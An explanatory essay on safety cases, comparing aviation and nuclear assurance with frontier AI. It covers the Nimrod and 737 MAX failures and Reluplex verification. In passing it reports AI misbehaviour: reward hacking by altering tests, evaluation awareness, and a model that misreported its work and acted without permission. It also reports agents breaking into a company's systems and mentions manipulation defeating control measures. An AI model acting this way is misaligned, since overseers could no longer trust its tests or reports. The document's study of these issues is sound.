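# Aviation-style safety cases and capability jumps in AI

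## What a safety case is, and why AI is said to resist one

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and environment. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil installations need one before a regulator will license them, and companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) now want to write safety cases too. Engineers use "assurance" to mean the wider work of building justified confidence that a system is safe enough.

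It is not yet clear how well safety cases will work for AI. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI set out its plans and conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. The reasons depend on what a safety case contains and how an AI model is made.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

The standard definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which describes "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the safety of a system in a given application and environment. The Military Aviation Authority, the ministry's air safety regulator, interprets this definition in *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation*. The operating context comes first, because nobody can work out a system's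 hazards without knowing where and how people will use it. The argument comes next and determines what evidence the engineers need to collect.

Suppose the owner of a six-storey office block wants to open a new passenger lift. A very small safety case for it might run as follows.

- Claim: this lift is safe enough to carry up to eight people in this building, given a service every month.
  - Hazard: the car falls.
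    - Claim: if the ropes fail, the emergency brake stops the car within a safe distance.
    - Evidence: load tests on the ropes; a drop test with a full car.
  - Hazard: a door opens onto an empty shaft.
    - Claim: no door can open unless the car is standing behind it.
    - Evidence: a test of the lock on every floor; an analysis of what the controller does when a sensor fails.

The argument is the reasoning that connects one level to the next. The drop test is evidence that the brake works because a full car is the heaviest load the brake should ever have to hold, and because the tested brake is the same make as the one in the shaft. Without that reasoning, the test report would not show that the brake in the shaft works. As the Military Aviation Authority puts it, "evidence without argument is meaningless".

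The step from the two hazards to the top claim is easier to overlook. Dealing with both hazards makes the lift safe enough only if no other serious hazard exists. This list is plainly too short (it omits fire, for example), and a competent reviewer would send it back. The top claim also holds only for this building and this pattern of use. If a hospital buys the block and porters start wheeling beds into the lift, the owner needs a new argument. Engineers use the term "operating domain" for the conditions under which a system is meant to work and for which its makers have argued that it is safe.

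A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the open shaft. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Ropes, brakes and locks reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. What remains after all such measures is the residual risk, which someone has to decide to accept. British practice asks that the risk be "as low as reasonably practicable". This means the owner must add a further precaution unless the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove. The owner would have to add a cheap second lock to each door, but probably wouldn't have to rebuild the shaft to remove a minute chance of injury. In the British armed forces, a named person called the Duty Holder is accountable for keeping each risk to life both as low as reasonably practicable and tolerable. The second condition matters because a risk can be as low as reasonably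 practicable and still be too high to accept. Some industries set a numerical limit on the risk they will tolerate.

### From reactors to other industries

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Accidents did much to spread the method. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to mean following specific product design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that these rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole.

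A safety case shifts that burden. The regulator sets the objective, and the company must show that it has met that objective by whatever means suit the system. The starting presumption is that the system is unsafe. Railways and petrochemical installations on land and at sea came under such regimes, and the Ministry of Defence requires a safety case for all equipment it acquires. Typically the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a regulator or board of directors then decides whether to go ahead.

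Buhl and colleagues note that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do, and that critics say they create a false sense of assurance. This can happen when engineers start the case after finishing the design, a familiar problem in military aviation. They can no longer change anything important, so they make the best argument the existing evidence allows. The Military Aviation Authority calls the result an "apologetic Safety Case", and its revised rules require the armed forces to start the case at the concept stage and keep it up to date for as long as the aircraft is in service.

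### Capability and alignment in a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best that exist. Its core is a neural network, in effect a very large formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The hypothetical model in the sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues has a trillion parameters.

Developers build such a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the network goes through a vast quantity of text, much of it from the web, predicting each next piece, while a program adjusts the network's parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely. The sample case assumes 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations for this stage. Abilities such as translating Portuguese or finding a flaw in a web server develop because they help with prediction, without anyone programming them in. Developers discover these abilities largely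 by trying the model out.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned high scores. The grader may be a person who chooses between answers or software that checks whether a program runs. The behaviour that scores highly is not always what the developers intended. For example, a model asked to repair a program might learn to alter the test that checks the repair. Researchers call this reward hacking, which The Indian Express, in its report on OpenAI's plans, described as completing tasks in risky and unintended ways to get a higher reward.

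Capability is what a model can do. A model is aligned if its behaviour and aims match what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. A newer model is not necessarily better aligned. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. She said it was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done, and would push ahead with a task without asking permission. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the interview in his newsletter, thezvi.

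Once engineers know that a lift's brake can hold a full car and is in working order, they don't have to ask whether it will choose to. The developer of a frontier model may have to ask both what the model can do and what it will choose to do.

### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

The best-known scheme for applying safety cases to AI rests on that difference. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, take the top claim to be that a group of AI systems is unlikely to cause a catastrophe during a set period of use, with a probability below some threshold such as 0.1%. They sort the possible supporting arguments into four kinds:

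- Inability: the systems could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with no restrictions on them.
- Control: the systems cannot cause a catastrophe given the measures around them, such as monitoring, though they might be able to without those measures.
- Trustworthiness: the systems could cause a catastrophe but will not, because they robustly behave as their developers intend.
- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the systems to be safe.

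Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models grow more powerful. An inability argument is the simplest, but it no longer holds once the model can do the harmful thing. Control arguments have a similar limit, which *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) describes for a model that manipulates the people around it. Developers test control measures by having a red team, a group that plays the attacker, try to defeat them. The results are reassuring only if the red team is at least as good at finding attacks as the model is, which is hard to justify once the model's abilities are comparable to those of human experts. The developer then has to argue that the model is trustworthy, and so that it is aligned. Clymer and colleagues thought the main arguments of this kind would probably need fundamental research advances. They rated sixteen example arguments from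 across the scheme for practicality, strength and ability to scale to very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

Buhl and colleagues, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe a safety case as having a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and sketch an early example. The example covers a model open to anyone with a free online account. Its objective is a chance of less than one in ten million per year that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is that the model is unable to cause such an event, since tests show that it does not cross the red lines experts have set for dangerous capabilities. The case leaves a margin for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software that surrounds the model, and a further margin for additional training. It expires once improvements use up those margins, and the developer must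 then write a new one.

In the same year, the British government took up the method through the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests frontier models and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. AISI made safety cases a research programme. It started from the view that the models of the time lacked the capabilities to cause certain severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough to make the case. It judged that nobody could yet write a full case for much more advanced models, because every method of measuring or reducing the risk depended on unsolved research problems. It therefore set out to sketch cases, laying out the argument and evidence a developer would need and guessing at results that do not yet exist. Its partners included two frontier developers and several research groups, including Redwood Research,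 which works on control.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind had by then written safety cases, or something close to them, into their policies for highly capable models. Feakins and colleagues, who work in the older field of safety assurance at the University of York, object that the AI versions rely on tests of a finished model, when a safety case should shape the design from the start.

### The argument from capability jumps

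OpenAI published its statement on 28 September 2026, two months after its own AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It proposed that developers have structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called safety cases an aspiration and attributed the difficulty of matching aviation or nuclear power to "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". Mowshowitz welcomed the plan in thezvi, but said that no one knows how to write a safety case and that even the full list of guidelines would not amount to one for a sufficiently advanced system. By November, OpenAI was listing safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) among the processes it had introduced.

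OpenAI gives its reason in half a sentence. A fuller version of the argument would go like this:

1. To write a sound safety case, developers must be able to list the system's hazards.
2. They must be able to carry evidence from earlier versions of the system over to the new one.
3. They must be able to learn from tests how the system will behave in use.
4. A capability jump, which a frontier model can undergo and an aircraft or a reactor does not, can defeat all three.
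5. So a frontier model is harder to assure than an aircraft or a reactor.

A capability jump here means a large gain in what a model can do, either from one model to its successor or between two points in a single training run.

AI developers start their list of hazards much as the lift engineers do. Clymer and colleagues ask them to replace the vague claim that a system "won't cause a catastrophe" with specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's parameters leaving the company's server. The lift engineers can draw up their list because they know everything the lift does. But an AI model may acquire an emergent capability, an ability that weaker models lacked and nobody predicted, and the list will omit any hazard that comes with it.

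The sample case by Buhl and colleagues includes margins because of the premise about earlier evidence. As long as a model improves by less than the margin, last year's tests still support this year's claim. A jump could exceed the margin. It could also change the kind of argument the developer needs, because tests showing that the old model was too weak to do harm do little to show that a stronger one is trustworthy. AISI made a milder version of this point in 2024, when it called experience with less capable models helpful but insufficient.

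Clymer and colleagues single out two of the ways tests can mislead even without a capability jump. One is distribution shift, a difference between test conditions and real use. For example, thousands of users may try much harder than the evaluators did to trick a model into breaking its rules. The other is the "black swan", an input that makes the model misbehave catastrophically and is so rare that it never appeared in testing, but common enough to appear among millions of real requests.

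A third possibility, which has no counterpart in a lift, is that the model may recognise that it is being tested (researchers call this evaluation awareness) and behave differently as a result. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports an example from an article in *The Atlantic* by David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left the company. In his example, a model works out what an alignment test is for, scores well on it, and behaves quite differently once in use. A jump in capability might make a model better at telling tests from real use.

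The conclusion compares AI with aircraft and reactors, so it depends on what is true of all three. Aircraft and reactor engineers also have to list hazards, reuse old evidence and trust their tests, and they must do so for failures so rare that no practical amount of testing would be likely to produce one.

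## Airliners and reactors: how a tiny failure rate is justified

Large passenger aircraft have the best-known target of this kind. Any failure that would destroy the aircraft should have an average probability of about one in a billion (10<sup>-9</sup>) per hour of flight. No manufacturer could test a system for a billion hours before selling it, so engineers justify the figure mainly by arguing from the aircraft's design, and they use tests to support parts of that argument.

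### Where the figure comes from

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airliners in the United States, took the target over from the Concorde programme. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers, recounts how British regulators arrived at it in the 1960s. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of these came from the design of the aircraft's own systems. That left an allowance of one in ten million hours for all such accidents together. Adding up every hazard to check the total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

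10<sup>-7</sup> ÷ 100 = 10<sup>-9</sup> per flight hour

A failure condition is a state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures, such as the loss of all pitch control. The target applies to each condition separately. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that if a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meets the target and flies for 30 years, there is about a one in ten chance that any of them ever suffers a given failure condition.

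So the 10<sup>-9</sup> figure comes from a rough estimate and a convenient guess. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. It also warns manufacturers that a calculated probability below 10<sup>-9</sup> is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

Engineers classify each failure condition by how much harm it would do, and the class determines how rare it must be, so not every failure has to meet this target.

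| Class | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the crew | About 1 in 10 million |
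| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition. Engineers must assume that any part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is.

### Why testing cannot reach it

Suppose that failures occur at random, at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability that a test lasting T hours produces no failures is then e<sup>-rT</sup>. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, engineers need a test so long that a system with rate r would have had only a 5% chance of getting through it. Setting e<sup>-rT</sup> equal to 0.05 gives

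T = ln(20) ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

For a rate of one in a billion per hour, T is about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. A thousand aircraft would still need to fly continuously for 340 years without a single failure.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation at NASA for a stricter requirement, a one in a billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for the first failure was 1.14 million years with one unit on test and 114 years with 10,000. They thought such systems would usually be too expensive to test more than ten at once.

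Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treat a probability as a degree of belief that evidence can revise. In their model, an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t<sub>0</sub> hours without failing should put the chance of a further t hours without failure at t<sub>0</sub> ÷ (t<sub>0</sub> + t). After 1,000 faultless hours, the chance of another 1,000 is only one half. To have even odds on a billion faultless hours, the observer must first watch a billion, unless they had good reason to trust the program before the test began. Most of what aviation engineers do besides testing is meant to supply such reasons.

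Repairing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the wait by much. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it brings a smaller benefit. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers have to watch the repaired program for a long time before they can trust it as much as the old one.

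### Independent parts and known physics

Redundancy does much of the work that testing can't. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic systems and can fly on either. Each fails about once in 100,000 hours. Engineers can confirm that rate, because the formula above asks for 300,000 hours of testing, which a hundred units on test benches would accumulate in about four months. If the two systems fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

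10<sup>-5</sup> × 10<sup>-5</sup> = 10<sup>-10</sup>

The calculation assumes that the crew or a mechanic notices the first failure promptly. If one system could fail and go unnoticed for 1,000 hours, the risk of losing both would be up to a thousand times higher. The FAA therefore asks manufacturers to eliminate hidden failures where they can and to limit how long the rest stay hidden. It accepts a design in which the failure rate multiplied by the hidden time is no more than 1 in 1,000. For these hydraulic systems, that means a check at least every 100 hours.

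The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, which is harder to establish. A burst tyre could cut both sets of pipes, or a mechanic could make the same mistake on both pumps. Engineers go through the aircraft zone by zone to see which systems lie close together, then consider outside events such as bird strikes and lightning. They also look for shared errors in design, manufacture and maintenance. They have a strong incentive to be thorough because the FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The loss of both pumps, for example, would count as one failure if they might fail for the same reason.

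Known physics is another reason for confidence. Engineers have studied for decades how metal fatigues and seals wear. Most of these effects are also continuous, so a bracket that holds ten tonnes will hold nine. Engineers can therefore test a part under more stress than it will meet in service, or make it stronger than it needs to be, and infer that it will cope with ordinary use. The drop test of a lift's brake with a full car relies on the same reasoning.

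### Software needs a different argument

Software fails because of design mistakes, not wear. These mistakes are in the code from the day someone writes it, and they cause a failure when a particular combination of inputs occurs. A small change in input can also change software's behavior abruptly, whereas a bracket responds gradually to changes in load. A program that works at 140 knots and at 142 may fail at 141, so engineers cannot test only the extremes and trust everything in between.

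The obvious remedy is redundancy, as in hydraulics. Separate teams write several versions of a program from the same specification, and the computer takes a majority vote. Butler and Finelli calculate that if three versions each fail once in a million runs, and the program runs once a second, the system would fail about 10<sup>-8</sup> times per hour, provided the versions fail independently. Without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

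John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently in the 1980s. They had 27 versions written and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, enough to reject the assumption at the 99% confidence level. One explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working separately make mistakes in the same places. Those programs were much less reliable than flight software, and Butler and Finelli point out that an experiment could not settle whether very reliable programs fail independently. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours and failed together once in ten million, joint failures would be a thousand times more common than independence would predict, but engineers could run the versions for a century and probably never see one.

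For airliner software, regulators rely instead on development standards. The main one is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives and level E has none. Developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement. Testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For example, if the software permits reverse thrust only when the aircraft's weight is on its wheels and the wheels are turning, the tests must show that changing either condition alone can change whether reverse thrust is permitted. Military and Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes traceability between requirements and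 code as central to certification. Neural networks don't easily provide it, because their behaviour comes from training.

None of these objectives yields a failure rate. DO-178C gives no guidance on methods that predict reliability from measurements of the development process. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the explanation that those methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini thought the approach of earlier editions amounted to requiring a very low failure probability, admitting that nobody could prove it, and certifying the software by some other, insufficient method.

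Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found their earlier message still valid. They also suggested that careful development gives engineers some reason to believe that a program has no faults at all, and so will never fail, but no reason to believe in a particular failure rate such as 10<sup>-9</sup>. They complained that the industry had collected little hard evidence of how well its practices work, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

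Some engineers think that any attempt to put a number on design faults wastes effort and encourages self-deception. But Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that where they can, a company that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

### Service history, slow change and a regulator's veto

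Since neither tests nor standards can establish the rate, the justification depends heavily on how similar aircraft have performed. Manufacturers may cite the record of comparable equipment on other aircraft if they show that it applies to the new one. The FAA asks for less analysis when a system is conventional, meaning that its purpose, technology and use closely resemble those of systems it has already approved. An airline fleet builds up flight hours far faster than a test bench, so some years in service can provide better evidence for a design than any test could.

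Such a record is weaker evidence about the next design. Littlewood and Strigini imagine a development method that has produced a sufficiently reliable system n times out of n. An observer with no other information should put the chance of another success at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes that is 11 in 12, far too low for an airliner. Long records can also end suddenly. The Bell telephone network's switches reportedly stayed within their limit of three minutes of lost service a year until a large outage in January 1990.

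Engineers therefore prefer to change a trusted design in small steps and to leave each version in service long enough to learn from it. Even a small change can cause problems, though. Strengthening one part of a structure sometimes shifts the strain to a part not designed to bear it, and some large software programs reach a point where the next fix is as likely to do harm as good. Small steps help most when engineers understand how the parts interact.

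Finally, a manufacturer cannot sell an airliner for passenger service without a certificate from an outside regulator, which can refuse it or ask for more evidence first. This gives the manufacturer a reason to find problems early, while changing the design is still cheap.

### Certified aircraft and safety cases for reactors

Manufacturers certify civil airliners mainly by showing that the aircraft comply with regulations and recognised standards, although comparisons between AI and aviation, including OpenAI's, can give the impression that certification rests on safety cases. Manufacturers do write detailed safety assessments of the aircraft's systems, and these contain plenty of argument, but regulators don't require one overall safety case for the aircraft in its intended use. Explicit safety cases are the norm in British military aviation, air traffic control and nuclear power.

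Under either approach, testing the finished system is not enough. Feakins and colleagues point out that the safety of aircraft, too, depends on decisions made throughout development.

Reactor engineers estimate rare accidents by probabilistic risk assessment. They start with an event that could lead to an accident, such as the loss of power from the grid, and follow what happens as each safeguard works or fails. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a plant loses grid power once in 20 years, that both emergency generators fail on one such occasion in 1,000, and that the operators then fail to restore cooling in time on one occasion in ten. The frequency of this accident is

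1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/200,000 per year

The engineers repeat this for every sequence they can identify and add up the results to estimate how often the reactor's core would be damaged. To work out the chance that a safeguard fails, they use a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the failure and traces it back to the faults in individual parts that could cause it. A team under Norman Rasmussen carried out the first full study of this kind for the American government in 1975.

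The method shows which sequences contribute most to the risk, and this is useful even when the total is doubtful. But the total leaves out any accident that nobody thought of. Littlewood and Strigini also observe that such assessments conventionally count physical failures and omit design faults, although these seem to have caused many accidents in complex systems.

A nuclear reactor has a protection system that shuts it down when something goes wrong. Under draft guidance from Britain's Nuclear Installations Inspectorate in 1991, nobody should assume a failure probability below 10<sup>-4</sup> per demand for safety-critical software. However good the software seemed, its designers could claim at most that it would work 9,999 times out of 10,000 when called on. By the same arithmetic as before, about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure would support that claim with 95% confidence,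 and engineers can run that many.

A plant that needs a lower failure probability than its computers can be credited with must have an independent backup. Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system at Sizewell B, a reactor on the Suffolk coast, had to achieve 10<sup>-7</sup>. If the computers are credited with only 10<sup>-4</sup>, the backup must reduce the probability by another factor of a thousand. Sizewell B has a second protection system that contains no software. For the later UK EPR design, the required figure was 10<sup>-9</sup>. British regulators objected to the design's original control systems in 2009, and the companies behind it added a backup without computers.

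Littlewood and Strigini think no single numerical limit suits every system, and they deny having proposed one. A protection system with a few lines of code can support a stronger claim than the software that runs air traffic control. The British rule still avoids the difficulty with airliner software, because it limits the claim to what evidence can support and makes the designers find the remaining safety elsewhere.

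### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led an independent review and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. He concluded that fuel, most probably from an overflow during refuelling, had reached a very hot air pipe in a bay near the wing. The pipe was part of the original 1969 design, and later modifications, including the one for in-flight refuelling, had increased the danger.

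The Nimrod had a safety case that was supposed to identify this kind of hazard. The defence company BAE Systems prepared it for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. By then the Nimrod had been flying for over 30 years, and the people involved generally assumed that it was safe. Haddon-Cave found that they had treated the case as a paperwork exercise, and he called the document "a lamentable job from start to finish". When BAE Systems presented the work as complete, it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and it did not make the scale of this clear to the ministry. The ministry's project team accepted the case, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported it without proper scrutiny.

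Assuming that 30 years of flying had shown the aircraft to be safe was a statistical mistake as well as a cultural one. Even half a million flight hours without a fire of this kind would show, with 95% confidence, only that such fires happen less than about once in 170,000 hours. The record also mixed flights from before and after the modifications. Even without statistics, engineers who had inspected the bay with an open mind could have seen that fuel pipes were close to a source of ignition.

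Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, have people who knew the aircraft write them, and rename them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. It did set up the Military Aviation Authority in response to the review. Nearly a decade later, the authority's audits still found that people in military aviation poorly understood how to develop and use a robust safety case, especially when buying new aircraft.

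### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX failed under the other system, certification against standards. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and a software function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It would act only if the aircraft had both a steep angle to the airflow and a high g-force, and it could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees. During development, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it needed no g-force signal and could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. If a false angle reading continued after the pilots countered MCAS, it would act again a few seconds later.

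Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", and kept that classification after the change. A major failure may occur as often as once in 100,000 hours, and the ban on single failures doesn't apply to it. So Boeing could let MCAS depend on one sensor at a time. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the rules would have forbidden that design.

The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the movement of the tail, correct it, and switch off the electric motor that drove it if the problem continued. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined this assumption in September 2019. In Boeing's simulator tests, engineers had moved the tail directly, without simulating the sensor failure that would set MCAS off. The test pilots therefore had only the tail movement to deal with, while the pilots of the two lost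 aircraft also faced a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. A congressional investigation later reported that Boeing had assumed pilots would react within four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

The regulator also lacked the facts it needed to judge whether to refuse approval. Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know that the function now worked at low speeds. In a 2021 agreement with American prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived those officials. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's staff.

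MCAS now compares two sensors and activates only once each time they show a steep angle. In 2020 Congress passed a law telling the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failures and of how quickly pilots respond to them. When a manufacturer relies on the crew to handle a failure, the FAA now asks it to verify that the warning appears, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. The FAA does not ask for a probability of human error, because it considers estimating one infeasible at present.

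### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, the engineer who had tested independent software versions with Knight, drew on cases like the Nimrod's to argue that the format encourages confirmation bias. Engineers who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. She wanted them to look for ways the system could be unsafe, as traditional hazard analysis does. She also criticized the lack of evidence that safety cases work.

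Defenders of safety cases accept that they can become "paper safety", a danger that Haddon-Cave himself warned of and a phrase now common in the field. Feakins and colleagues blame the practice of writing a case to confirm that a system is safe. They argue that it should record a search for hazards that continues throughout development. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues give him the same answer, that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence about risk.

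A more practical reply is to build disagreement into the method. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in assurance, propose that authors record and investigate every doubt that could defeat a claim, and that they also consider the case against the system. This meets part of Leveson's objection, but people who may want the project to go ahead still choose the doubts, unless an outsider can add to the list.

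The 737 MAX suggests that the bias also occurs outside safety cases. Boeing's engineers were classifying hazards, which is closer to what Leveson recommends, and they still made an assumption about pilots that suited the design. In both failures, nobody with enough knowledge and independence tried to overturn a favourable belief. Leveson's complaint about missing evidence is harder to answer, though it also applies to the development standards.

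### Conditions that made assurance work

Aircraft and reactor engineers have justified very low failure rates when most of the following conditions held. Their worst mistakes came when they assumed a condition held when it did not.

1. **A bounded operating domain.** The claim is explicit about its limits because, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains, no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions.
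2. **A nearly complete list of hazards.** Engineers know what the system does well enough to work out how it can cause harm, and they classify each hazard correctly.
3. **Measurable parts and known physics.** Tests can establish how often individual parts fail, and results under heavy stress support conclusions about ordinary use.
4. **Independent safeguards.** Engineers have good evidence that the safeguards will not fail together.
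5. **Traceable behaviour.** Every function comes from a requirement, and someone has checked that the system does nothing else that matters.
6. **Relevant experience and slow change.** Similar systems have long service records, and each new version differs little enough for the old evidence to apply.
7. **Claims within reach of the evidence.** Where tests cannot support the figure required of one component, another safeguard supplies the difference.
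8. **Realistic assumptions about people.** Operators have been shown to notice a failure and respond in time, under the conditions they would really face.
9. **An informed outsider who can refuse.** The reviewer has the relevant facts, the expertise to challenge them, and the power to stop the project.

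## Neural networks in aircraft and driverless cars

Engineers can't trace the behaviour of a neural network in an aircraft or a car back to written requirements, so it doesn't meet one of the conditions that made earlier assurance work. Several others can still hold. The network does a single job, its makers can state the circumstances in which it will operate, and people can usually tell when it has failed. Aviation regulators have so far judged this to be enough only for less critical functions. On the roads, one company's driverless cars have covered hundreds of millions of miles.

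### Requirements, code and training data

In conventional airliner software, an inspector can find the lines of code that implement each requirement. This isn't possible with a neural network, because training spreads the behaviour over thousands or millions of numbers, and nobody can say what any one of them is for.

Testing is also less informative for neural networks. With ordinary software, testers check that their tests have run every part of the code, because an untested part may do something nobody asked for. But every input to a network exercises all of its nodes to some degree. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage. Testers would learn almost nothing from that test about how the network will handle the next input.

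Training data replaces part of the written requirements. Suppose engineers train a network to find runways in camera images. They can't write down which arrangements of pixels make a runway, so they collect examples. If none of the examples shows a runway under snow, the engineers have left out a requirement, perhaps without noticing. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of existing standards to this change from requirements to data. Another source of error is the transfer of the network from the powerful machines used for training to a small onboard computer, which may not produce exactly the same answers.

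### What engineers proved about ACAS Xu

One way to connect a requirement to a trained network is to prove mathematically that the network meets it. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes in the speeds and relative positions of its own aircraft and a nearby one, and gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

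The developers of ACAS Xu first stored its advice in a lookup table that needed over 2 gigabytes of memory, which raised doubts about whether it would fit on certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time left before the two aircraft are at about the same height. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 internal nodes in six layers.

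Engineers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. These tests could not rule out bad advice from the networks, because distance, angle and speed vary continuously and some encounters always fall between the tested ones. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) aimed to check every encounter in a given region at once.

Their method exploits the simplicity of the nodes. Each node, called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. For any given pattern of "on" and "off" nodes, the network is a set of linear equations, and a long-established procedure called the simplex method can determine whether any input satisfies them. But a network with 300 nodes has 2<sup>300</sup> patterns, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, which is too many to check one by one.

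A toy network with one input x and two nodes shows how the proof works:

a = max(0, x)  b = max(0, −x)  output = a − b

The program proves that inputs between 0 and 1 never give an output above 1 by searching for a counterexample. If x is positive, a equals x and b is zero, so the output equals x and cannot exceed 1. If x is zero, the output is also zero. No counterexample exists, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range.

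Reluplex avoids working through most of the patterns. It begins with values that may break the ReLU rule at some nodes and repairs those nodes one at a time. It splits a node into separate "on" and "off" cases only after repairing that node five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the nodes often settled the rest.

They proved for 42 of the networks that, within set ranges of distance and speed, the advice is never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. Proving the two versions of this property took about 11 hours of computing in total. Another property was that "clear of conflict" should always score well when the intruder is far away and much slower. Proving this for 41 networks took about 110 hours, and the program ran out of time on the other four.

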